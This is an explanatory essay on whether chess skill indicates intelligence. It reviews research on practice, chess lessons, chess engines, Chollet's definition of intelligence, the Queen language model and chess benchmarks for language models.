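All these hours come from memory, and some players were recalling practice from decades earlier. Strong players who cannot remember may assume they practised a lot, which would inflate the link between practice and skill, while those who credit talent may guess too low, which would weaken it. Burgoyne and colleagues say it is unclear which error is larger. The estimates get some support from the fairly similar correlations between rating and solitary hours in three samples that Charness and his co-workers had studied (0.48 to 0.60) and in Argentina (0.42).

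Even if players remembered their practice hours accurately, the surveys would not establish that practice causes higher ratings. Players who win may practise more because they enjoy winning. Players who improve slowly may give up, so a survey of active players would miss many people who worked hard but improved little. Ability may also affect both rating and practice hours, and the surveys above did not include an intelligence test that could separate its effect from that of practice.

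Computer records of practice don't rely on players' memories. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) analysed the logged practice and results of 44,213 players on Chess.com. The players spent more than 90 percent of their time on games. Activities that resembled deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per unit of time as playing. If that ratio held for someone who played for nine hours and studied for one, the hour of study would account for about 29 percent of their expected improvement.

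The logs are much better evidence of how people spent their time online than their recollections are. But they leave out books and club games, and players chose how to train, so more motivated or more able people may have chosen study more often. Howard (2013), in *Practice other than playing games apparently has only a modest role*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Chess.com sample is the better guide to how much an hour of study or play helps, at least for ordinary online players, because it is large and its records are timed.

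### The dispute over deliberate practice

A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara, Zach Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that practice explained 26 percent of the variance in performance for games, 21 percent for music, 18 percent for sports and 4 percent for education. In *Deliberate practice* (2014), Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues focused on chess and music. They used six chess studies with more than 1,000 players, according to Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned*. After they corrected for measurement error, practice explained 34 percent of the variance in chess skill.

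Practice explains 34 percent of the variance in chess skill, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Mental ability has a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill, so it explains about 6 percent of the variance, or 7 percent after a similar correction. The amount someone has practised therefore predicts their rating far better than their test scores do.

In 1993, Ericsson and his co-authors wrote that their theory of deliberate practice could provide "a sufficient account of the major facts" about exceptional performance. In 2014, Ericsson added that mechanisms acquired through practice "gradually circumvent the role of any basic general cognitive capacities", a passage that Burgoyne and colleagues quote in their meta-analysis of mental ability and chess.

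Hambrick's group replied that practice leaves most of the variance unexplained, so other things must matter. Burgoyne and colleagues tested this in 2019 by reanalysing data from the Charness study, which Ericsson had called "the most compelling and detailed evidence" for his view of chess. When they included every kind of chess experience they had data on, along with starting age, and corrected for random measurement error, they explained 63 percent of the variance in peak rating, which left 37 percent unexplained. The group also argued that if experience bypassed ability, mental tests should predict job performance less well among experienced employees, and several studies have found no such decline.

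Neither argument is decisive. The unexplained variance includes everything the researchers did not measure, such as good coaching, motivation and the quality of practice, so it is not an estimate of talent. Job experience is also a weak stand-in for deliberate practice, since most people do not spend their time at work on exercises designed to improve their performance.

Ericsson's defenders can say that studies which only count hours miss what makes practice deliberate. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) argue that the meta-analyses included many measures of practice that was not tailored to the individual. In their own study of 178 chess players, the quality and individualisation of practice substantially affected how well it predicted skill. The 2019 reanalysis by Burgoyne and colleagues gives this defence less support. If teachers make study more effective, players who have had lessons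 should improve more from each hour of study. Burgoyne and colleagues found no such effect, although years of lessons are a crude measure of good teaching.

The theory could also become impossible to refute. Wiesend (2022) observes in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* that someone can always say afterwards that the practice was not of the right quality. A fair test has to define good practice before anyone looks at the ratings.

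### Intelligence and practice over a career

Vaci and colleagues tested whether practice and intelligence change each other's effects on chess skill, whereas researchers who argue over how much variance each explains tend to treat them as competing explanations. Among the 90 Austrian players they studied, the more intelligent gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak, and kept their skill better in old age.

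The result should be read with a good deal of caution. The statistician Wiesend confirms that the players were the ones Grabner, Stern and Neubauer had tested for their 2007 paper. Vaci and colleagues had ratings from 1994 to 2016 but only one set of intelligence scores, from 2003 and 2004. They measured practice by the number of tournament games per year, although Charness had found that tournament play was a weaker predictor than study.

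Wiesend's most serious objection is that Vaci and colleagues left out the terms that would have allowed for differences between individual players. They had roughly 1,800 observations, about 20 per player, but only 90 players and so only 90 intelligence scores. Observations of the same person resemble one another, and an analysis that treats them as independent will make its estimates look much more precise than they are. When Wiesend fitted a similar model to 90 German players, playing more games appeared to raise ratings. After he added the missing terms, the effect disappeared in adults.

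That is a strong reason to doubt the estimates for practice, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding on intelligence. The German database contains no intelligence scores, so Wiesend could not check whether brighter players gained more. His complaint that intelligence changes with age also matters less than it seems, since IQ scores compare people with others of their own age and people's relative positions are fairly stable in adulthood. The journal rejected his critique and did not change the paper. The idea that able players learn faster remains plausible, but this study is too small and too contested to establish it on its own.

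### Whether chess lessons raise general ability

If chess made people more intelligent, a rating earned through practice would still be a sign of intelligence, because the practice would have raised both. Psychologists call the effect of learning one skill on another transfer. Near transfer is between closely related tasks, as when someone who can drive one car drives another. Far transfer is between tasks that are less alike, as would happen if chess lessons improved a child's mathematics or reasoning. An old theory holds that skills transfer to the extent that two tasks share elements. Under this theory, little chess skill should carry over, since much of it is knowledge of particular arrangements of pieces.

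Sala and Gobet combined experiments in which some pupils received chess lessons and others did not, because surveys of players cannot show whether learning chess raises mental ability. On average, the chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.44. The advantage was 0.38 in mathematics, 0.25 in literacy and 0.33 on tests of mental ability, which is about 5 IQ points. Chess players outscore non-players by half a standard deviation, so at face value lessons could account for roughly two-thirds of that gap.

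Most of these studies had a passive control group, whose members carried on as usual. This is a problem because children who get a new activity, a visiting teacher and the expectation of doing better may try harder on the final test, whatever the activity is. An active control group guards against this by giving the other children something equally novel, such as a different game. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and in that study the chess group's advantage was 0.10.

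One study is weak evidence, so Sala and Gobet compared chess with other kinds of training. Music lessons produced an advantage of 0.25 over passive control groups and 0.03 over active ones. Working-memory training produced advantages of 0.18 and 0.05, respectively. The same pattern probably holds for chess, though that is an inference. Sala and Gobet also urged funders to consider abandoning this line of research, a strong recommendation given how few chess experiments have had a proper comparison group.

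The largest trial, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, covered 4,009 Year 5 pupils (aged nine or ten) in 100 English primary schools across 11 local education authorities. An experienced player gave each chess class 30 hours of lessons during the 2013–14 school year, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. The evaluators assigned whole schools at random, according to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of studies. The comparison schools were a passive control group and carried on as usual. The outcome was each child's mathematics result in the national tests at the end of primary school, a year after the lessons ended.

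*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the trial, and a journal published the evaluation the following year. The chess pupils did not do significantly better in mathematics, as the grandmaster Ian Rogers explained to a disappointed chess public in *School Chess Fails PR Test*. The trial used a passive control group, which usually makes a treatment look more effective than it is, so the lack of a significant effect is more informative than a positive result would have been.

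How large an effect could the trial have missed? Pupils in the same school tend to have similar results, which makes 4,009 children much less informative than 4,009 unrelated ones. If differences between schools account for 15 percent of the variance in scores, a reasonable guess, the standard error of the comparison is

√(4/4009 × (1 + 39 × 0.15)) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations

where 39 is the number of schoolmates that an average pupil had in the trial. A true effect of 0.38, the average for mathematics in the meta-analysis, would then have produced a significant result more than 99 times in 100. A true effect of 0.10 would have done so less than one time in four. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the large benefits in the earlier literature, but it cannot rule out a small one. Such uncertainty is common. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) examined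 141 large school trials and found that the 95 percent intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average, or about 0.15 either side of the estimate.

The trial measured school mathematics rather than general intelligence, and it did so a year later, when any short-lived benefit could have faded. Its thirty hours of chess were also few compared with the thousands that serious players put in. Mathematics was still a sensible outcome to measure, since numerical ability correlates with chess skill more strongly than verbal or visuospatial ability does.

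### How lessons weaken the proxy

Current evidence suggests that lessons and study raise chess skill much more than general ability, so a rating partly reflects how much someone has studied. Suppose a school teaches chess to every pupil and their average skill rises by one standard deviation. Based on the correlation of 0.24, we would expect their average IQ to be 3.6 points higher, but the lessons may not have changed it at all. The correlation comes from people who chose how much to play, and it need not hold when a whole group is assigned lessons.

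The same problem affects comparisons between individuals. In Gobet and Campitelli's equation, having had a coach is worth 168 rating points, so a coached player and an uncoached one could differ by that much with identical ability and identical hours with others. (Coaches may also pick promising pupils, in which case some of the 168 points reflect ability after all.)

Adjusting for practice would help, but not by very much. If practice correlates with rating at 0.58 and is unrelated to intelligence, then among people with equal practice the correlation between rating and intelligence rises from 0.24 to

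0.24 / √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.29

which is still less than 9 percent of the variance. The assumption that practice is unrelated to intelligence is also doubtful. Among the Oxfordshire schoolchildren whom Bilalić and colleagues tested, the brighter ones had practised more, so subtracting the effect of practice would also subtract some of the evidence of ability.

If brighter players do learn faster, a rating combined with the hours taken to reach it should indicate intelligence better than the rating alone. FIDE's list doesn't distinguish a player who reached 2200 in 3,000 hours from one who needed 23,000. To find out how much knowing the hours improves the estimate, researchers would have to test beginners' intelligence first and then log their study and play as they improve, rather than asking them to remember it years later.

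## Programs built only to play chess

Chess engines play better than any person ever has, but they can't read a sentence or add up a bill. This is the strongest argument against treating chess as a proxy for intelligence in machines.

Chess computers caught up with the best players in about twelve years. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 of them and won every game, which he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* surprised few people. He narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* describes two drawn matches that followed, between Vladimir Kramnik and the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and between Kasparov and Deep Junior in 2003. No human player can now compete with the top engines.

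### How the engines became strong

A chess engine's search and its evaluator, which scores positions, get their strength from human design, computing power and self-play, in proportions that vary a lot between engines.

Deep Blue relied on human design and computing power. IBM's engineers wrote its evaluator by hand as a list of features that make a position good or bad, and put it on purpose-built chips. Between the 1996 and 1997 matches, they expanded the list from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade, and he had helped write a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. In 1996 he admitted he had not understood that computers would match people through brute force rather than skill at choosing which moves to examine.

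AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, trained its neural network by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules but no human games or handwritten evaluator. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, credit it with showing that self-play alone could surpass the strongest engines with handwritten evaluators. People still designed the learning method, and the self-play took a great deal of computing power. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, followed the same approach. Stockfish started with a handwritten evaluator and later replaced it with a neural network, but kept its fast search.

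### Hofstadter's prediction

In 1979 it was reasonable to think that programs built only to play chess would never beat the best humans. The best programs then played like good amateurs, and experiments suggested that human experts choose moves by recognising kinds of position, which programs could not do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter therefore predicted, in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. When offered a game, it might answer, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

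He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside whatever system one is working in. A program with that ability could not be limited to playing chess, and he expected that no program would beat everybody without it.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Davis judged that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction. Deep Blue could only produce excellent moves. It had no idea of poetry and knew remarkably little about chess. It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally).

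Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. Davis had allowed for this possibility, arguing that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more adaptable than one who can't, whoever won at chess. He was probably right, but Hofstadter had made a different claim, that winning at chess would require this adaptability.

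Hofstadter changed his mind before Kasparov lost. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times story from February 1996, quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He now ranked chess below music and literature. In the same article, Simon disagreed. He was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking because it could recognise useless lines of play and discard them.

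By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about the significance of the result. In an interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes, Kasparov's defeat comes first in a list of supposedly unreachable goals that had fallen. The list goes on through Go and translation to writing poetry. He found the whole sequence terrifying. Taken alone, Deep Blue had lowered his opinion of chess. As the first of many such results, it lowered his confidence that any human ability was out of reach. (The second conclusion owes more to the language models at the end of the list than to Deep Blue.)

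People who treat chess as weaker evidence of intelligence after a machine masters it invite the suspicion that they are changing the standard because a machine met it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. After he and others were proved wrong, he noticed many people rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. The suspicion is fair if a critic's only argument is that a machine can now play well, so critics need a reason that would have applied before the machine succeeded.

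### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers such a reason. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Leaving out some averaging, the definition for a single task comes to

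intelligence shown ≈ (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the useful information the system had before it began to learn, and experience is the useful information it picked up while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training did not supply. The full version averages over all tasks in the chosen range.

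Chollet expresses these quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. No general procedure can find that length, so nobody can calculate the score for a real system. The formula still helps in reasoning about which kinds of performance count as evidence.

A developer can raise a program's skill by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data, without making it any better at learning something new. Deep Blue is the clearest case of built-in knowledge. It learned almost nothing, so its play reflected the intelligence of its engineers, who, unlike the program, could have worked on a different problem.

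Training data can also produce skill without generalisation. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with a suitable action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well. AlphaZero is more sophisticated because it has to judge positions unlike any in its training. Its generalisation difficulty under Chollet's formula is therefore above zero, but it has enormous experience and plays only one game.

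One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 through 45,000 years of self-play, or nearly 400 million hours. The Argentine chess masters in Gobet and Campitelli's survey needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average to become masters. The ratio is roughly 36,000 to one, though the comparison is imprecise because the games differ. Five beat top professionals, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

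Nobody is born knowing chess. Unlike a program built only to play the game, a child who has learned the rules and played some games has to manage the rest with abilities that also serve for reading and arithmetic. Chollet concludes that we can safely assume a person who plays at a high level is intelligent.

The evidence on people supports a weaker conclusion, since mental ability explains only about 6 percent of the variance in chess skill. Chollet's own formula suggests one reason, which is that a rating measures the skill a player reached but not the experience it took. That experience differed as much as eightfold among the Argentine masters.

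*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The case against chess engines requires only that weaker claim. Even someone who counts knowledge and finished skills as part of intelligence would want to see skills in more than one field.

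A more serious complication is that a learning method can be general even when the programs it produces are not. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, to the best of his knowledge, AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. DeepMind's researchers have since recast the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers) as a game and used the same kind of self-learning to find faster procedures for it. Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly implied that chess research would bring this kind of benefit. But researchers saw the analogy and trained a new program to use it, so AlphaZero's chess rating never measured what its method could do elsewhere.

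### What engines leave open

Chess engines show that strong chess does not require general ability, since they play well without it. Strong chess can still be evidence of general ability, because evidence does not have to be infallible. How good that evidence is depends on how often systems of the kind in question play strong chess without general ability.

Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after seeing strong chess = odds before × P(strong chess, given general ability) / P(strong chess, given no general ability)

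Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system in five has general ability. If developers build all the systems specially for chess, 90 percent might play well whether or not they have general ability, so a strong game leaves the probability of general ability at 20 percent. Now suppose that nobody built the systems for chess, and that half of those with general ability play well, against 5 percent of the others. A system with general ability is then 10 times as likely to play well, so a strong game raises the odds of general ability from 1:4 to 10:4, and the probability from 20 to 71 percent.

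The best defence of chess as a test for machines is therefore that engines belong to the first group. They show what a team can achieve when chess is the goal, but not that a system built for other purposes could play well by accident. A child at a school chess club resembles the second group, and a language model might too.

This defence only works under two conditions. The first is that the system had no special chess training, because otherwise its developers could have produced the skill just by supplying enough chess data. Bhaskar and colleagues cite work in which models of the same general type as a chatbot learned to play well this way. Including writing about chess in general training seems acceptable, since people read chess books too, but there is no sharp line between that and training on a huge collection of game records.

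The system must also have no engine inside it and no access to one. Otherwise its rating at least partly reflects the engine's strength. A recent model shows how easily a headline rating can hide an engine's contribution.

### Queen, a language model with an engine inside

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton presented Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves in English. They estimate its rating at 2697 on the website Lichess's scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. The general-purpose models they tested, which had no chess engine, were rated 1822 (GPT-5.6-Luna), 2071 (GPT-5.6-Sol) and 2201 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Queen has only about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. By its makers' account, that is roughly a thousandth as many as those models have.

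Queen reads the board through a network from Leela Chess Zero that plays at close to superhuman strength even without search. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the network's rating in the Princeton results as 2987, which is 290 points above Queen's. Queen's text comes from SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess training. Connecting layers let SmolLM3 use the network's internal representation of the position at every word it writes.

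Training had three stages:

- **Learning to read Leela.** The researchers froze both networks and trained the connecting layers on questions about positions. These began with where the pieces stand and ended with which moves would be legal or which squares under attack after a sequence of up to eight moves. Queen's accuracy on new questions of the hardest type was 96 percent.
- **Learning to explain.** GPT-5.6-Sol wrote explanations of 15,000 positions. The researchers discarded those that recommended bad or illegal moves and trained the model on the remaining 8,600 or so. Its rating at this point was 1782.
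- **Learning from its own analysis.** The model suggested three moves in a position and analysed the position after each. A different language model merged the three analyses into one explanation, and the researchers used Stockfish to filter out those that led to worse play. Queen then trained on the rest. Seven rounds of this took the rating from 1782 to 2697.

Novaknown reported that removing the Leela engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514. Both figures are in the paper, but they come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela only from the version that had finished the second stage, because the later rounds are expensive. At that stage, Queen's rating was 1782 with Leela and 514 without it. Nobody has run the seven later rounds on a version without Leela, so how much they would raise its rating is unknown.

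The comparison was otherwise reasonable. The version without Leela received a written list of every piece and its square, which contains the same information, and went through the same lessons, but it still could not play.

The 514, however, is more a floor than a measurement. The paper marks it with an asterisk and gives the same figure for another small model that lost all 32 of its games. Each model in the study played four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1400 would lose all 32 games at least half the time, so losing every game can't distinguish a rating of 514 from one of 1400.

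The puzzle results are better evidence of what Leela contributed. On 1,000 tactical positions, the version with Leela avoided a mistake on its first move 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the version without it. A mistake is a move that cuts the expected chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A version with Leela but without the lessons scored 1.3 percent and had the same floor rating of 514, so the engine helped only after the language model had learned to interpret its output.

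The 2697 rating is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 22 points out of 32, and a sample that small leaves a margin of error of up to about 160 points either way. That could explain why the rating seemed to fall from 2539 to 2434 in one round of training, but not the lead of nearly 500 points over the best general-purpose model.

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that Queen does more than repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen and Leela chose differently 53.8 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of independent judgement, because an imperfect copy of Leela would also often choose differently when the moves are nearly equal.

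Another of their experiments suggests that Queen's strength owes little to general language ability. They replaced the explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading general-purpose model, with ones that a program had assembled from templates, using Stockfish's old handwritten features. The resulting model was rated 2115 at the end of the second stage, compared with 1782 for the original, and 2497 three rounds later, compared with 2346.

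Queen also explains moves less well than it plays them. GPT-5.6-Sol graded how accurately each model used chess ideas such as forks and pins, giving Queen 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol is not an impartial judge of its own explanations, but Gemini also beat Queen, with 3.30. Queen's training did include deciding whether a position is checkmate and explaining why, which partly answers Davis's complaint about Deep Blue. Even so, Queen often justifies a good move with an idea that does not fit the position.

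Queen was built to put an engine's judgement into words, and it does this well. Its rating fails both conditions for evidence of general ability, because Queen contains an engine and trained on hundreds of thousands of chess positions. The three general-purpose models played without an engine, so their lower ratings, 1822 to 2201, are more informative. How much special chess training they had is less clear, because outsiders cannot inspect commercial developers' training data.

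## Chess games and puzzles as tests of language models

How much weight a general-purpose language model's chess results deserve depends on how the model is tested. Some tests show the model one position and ask for the best move, while others have it play whole games. Scores on both depend on chess skill and on other things, such as whether the model can read a board from a line of text and whether it answers in the required form.

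### Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, generated the positions with a program, so they appear nowhere else. The program plays the first six moves of a game at random for both sides to avoid openings that a model may have read about. Stockfish then plays the rest of the game at a randomly chosen strength. Afterward, Stockfish reviews the game at full strength to find positions where only one move is best and the weaker player missed it. The program discards positions where the best move simply takes an undefended piece, or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one. Five simulated games yield about one usable position.

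The model receives the position as a line of text rather than a picture. The text is in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row from Black's side. Letters stand for pieces, with capitals for White, and digits stand for runs of empty squares. A row written 6P1 has six empty squares, a white pawn and one more empty square. Before it can find a good move, the model has to work out from this text which pieces attack which squares.

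The model can write up to a million tokens (word fragments), as much text as several long novels, before it submits a move as four characters, such as b1c3. A program gives credit only if the move exactly matches Stockfish's choice, so even the second-best move earns nothing. A typical position in the middle of a game has 30 or more legal moves, so a model that guessed at random would be right about 3 percent of the time.

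In October 2026 Generality Labs, an organisation that audits AI tests, reviewed the puzzles and rated them "Verified". It also found that several versions of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token budget without submitting a move. The test counted those puzzles as failures, so Claude's scores partly depended on how briefly it could think. Epoch AI released version 2 of the test the same month. If a response breaks off early, the test now prompts the model to continue, and if the whole budget runs out, it asks for an immediate answer at the model's lowest reasoning effort. The new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable. Generality Labs had also complained that no public document explained how versions of the test differed, so Epoch AI released the benchmark's code and added a log of changes. Epoch AI also admitted that it could not establish which version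 of Stockfish it had used to create the puzzles because it had kept poor records.

### How people and models score on the puzzles

Epoch AI also gave 20 randomly chosen puzzles each to five chess players, who worked alone without an engine:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
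| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |

Player D's score is out of 19 because the player accidentally saw the engine's solution to one puzzle. Player E's rating comes from a website and the other four come from the US Chess Federation, so player E's is not on the same scale.

The scores only loosely follow the ratings. Player B did as well as a player rated 365 points higher, and better than player C. Twenty puzzles are too few to rank people reliably. If a player has a probability p of solving each puzzle, the standard error of the score over n puzzles is

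√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95 percent interval runs about two standard errors either side. A score of 75 percent on 20 puzzles has a margin of about 19 points, so the gap between players B and C could easily be luck.

When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40 percent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 55 models with 64 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That was a version 1 score, and developers have released stronger models since. With 100 puzzles, the score's margin of error is about 9 points either way, much smaller than the rise since December.

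The puzzles given to the human players were somewhat harder than the full set. Models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them, and subtracting that from GPT-5.6 Sol's score gives about 59 percent. The five players solved 57 of their 99 puzzles, or 58 percent. By this rough comparison, the best model in July did about as well as a mixed group of serious tournament players. The players spent only a few minutes on each puzzle, however, and might have done better with an hour. On the other hand, they did not have to read the board from a string of letters and digits, as the models did.

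### Games against a random mover

A chess game takes dozens of good decisions rather than the one a puzzle takes, and a single invalid reply can end it. In LLM CHESS, a test that Kolasani and colleagues published in December 2025, each model first plays 30 games as Black against a program that picks its legal moves at random. Almost any human player could beat this program.

On each turn the model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It has no record of the game so far. If it gives three invalid replies to the same request, or goes ten exchanges without moving, it loses. After 100 moves by each side, the game is a draw. The model's score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games. The Elo formula counts results the same way.

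Kolasani and colleagues divided the models into those that developers advertise as "reasoning" or "thinking" models, which write text for themselves before answering, and the rest. Averaged over the 44 models that scored above zero, the games ended like this:

| How the game ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkmated the random mover | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
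| Model lost through invalid replies | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Random mover checkmated the model | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The 0.7 percent amounts to about six wins in 870 games. Most of the other models' defeats came when they broke the format or kept proposing illegal moves until the test stopped the game. Another 35 models, which the table leaves out, lost all their games this way.

Small error rates matter because they compound over a game. Games with reasoning models lasted about 47 moves a side on average. A model with a 1 percent chance of forfeiting at each move would complete 47 moves only 62 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁷), and one with a 2 percent chance would do so 39 percent of the time.

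Invalid replies don't explain the whole gap between reasoning models and the others. Among games that ran to a chess result, reasoning models won about 60 percent and the others about 2.5 percent. The others typically shuffled their pieces around until they reached the move limit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games, which averaged 197 half-moves out of a possible 200. It could follow the instructions but could not checkmate an opponent that wasn't trying to avoid it.

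The reasoning models played better chess as well as making fewer procedural mistakes. In Stockfish's analysis, GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31 percent of its moves, while o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4 percent. The reasoning models also tended to be newer, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the text they write before answering.

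### What 30 games can show

Thirty games per model are enough to separate groups of models as different as these, but not to rank models with similar scores. For a model that scores 50 percent with no draws, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 32 to 68 percent. A model with a 10 percent chance of winning each game has a 4 percent chance of winning none of its 30.

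Draws reduce the margin of error because they score half a point, between a loss and a win. When Kolasani and colleagues had o4-mini play 74 games at low reasoning effort, it won 32, drew 41 and lost one. At those rates, the margin over 30 games is about 9 points, compared with 16 for the same average score without draws. That is still too wide to distinguish two models 5 points apart.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many games, because the error falls with the square root of the number of games. By the researchers' figures, o3 at low effort cost about $8 a game, so 30 games cost roughly $245 and 120 would have cost $980. They used the games against the random mover to find out which models could finish a game and were worth testing against a real opponent, not to rank the models precisely.

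### Supplying the board and the legal moves

The researchers then changed how two models, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, received information, and replayed the 30 games against the random mover. Both ran at low reasoning effort:

| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board supplied without asking | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves supplied without asking | 68.3 | 93.3 |
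| Both supplied, so that it only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Standard test, with the board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 96.7 when the test simply handed over what the model could already have asked for. Even without any allowance for draws, chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. Writing the board in FEN instead of as a grid of chess symbols helped almost as much, which is odd, because a person would find the grid far easier to read.

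Grok 3 Mini's gain of 10 points could be due to chance, but its drop from 63.3 to 36.7 without a list of legal moves is probably real. Kolasani and colleagues write in their main text that o4-mini improved without the list, but they compare its score of 86.7 with its score on the standard test, which used a different board format. Compared with the FEN version, where it scored 95.0, o4-mini did slightly worse without the list, as their appendix acknowledges. With 30 games in each setting, that difference could also be due to chance.

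Both o4-mini and the random mover were the same in the two rows of the table, yet under the Elo formula, scores of 73.3 and 96.7 percent correspond to ratings about 410 points apart. A good part of what the standard test measured in o4-mini was therefore its ability to manage a conversation with several possible actions. That ability is useful, and the researchers say they want to test it. But it is different from choosing a good move, and a single score presented as a measure of reasoning does not separate the two.

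Another of their experiments isolated the effect of invalid replies. DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reason well but often reply in an invalid form. The researchers had a model from the GPT-4.1 family combine each one's suggestions with those of a weaker model and write the reply. The combined systems never broke off a game. The score rose from 32.3 to 62.9 percent with DeepSeek-R1 and from 41.9 to 78.9 percent with Gemini, although the model writing the replies played chess poorly.

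The score can also understate an improvement in chess. When o4-mini received a list of the earlier moves, its blunders fell from 11.2 to 1.6 percent of its moves, but its score rose only from 73.3 to 76.7. Avoiding blunders adds little to the score when the opponent rarely punishes them.

Lists of legal moves have also helped in other tests. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post about a test called ChessBench, reports that a list raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8 to 73 percent. The post, whose summary Claude wrote, concludes that language models fail mainly because they lose track of the board. That may be part of it, but it can't explain the 27 percent of moves that were still illegal with the list, because copying a move from a list doesn't require knowing where the pieces are.

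Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Although they listed the legal moves with every puzzle, the rate of illegal answers ranged from 0.2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 9.0 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. They suspect that formatting errors are partly to blame. Muse Spark solved 32 percent of the puzzles, while Jev 1.13, a system that can only pick from the list and so never makes an illegal move, solved 7 percent. Studies should report the illegal-move rate separately from the quality of the legal moves, since a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

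A high score on such tests is easier to interpret than a low one. To solve most of a set of hard puzzles, a model has to read the board, find the move and write it down correctly. A model that fails may have stumbled at any of those steps. (A high score against the random mover is an exception, as it takes very little chess.)

### How o3 got a rating of 758

The best models in LLM CHESS then played Dragon 1, a version of the Komodo chess engine with adjustable strength. Its makers estimate that level 1 plays at about 250 on Chess.com's scale and that each further level adds 125 points. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, was rated 758, the highest in the study. No other model reached the average Chess.com user's rating of about 611.

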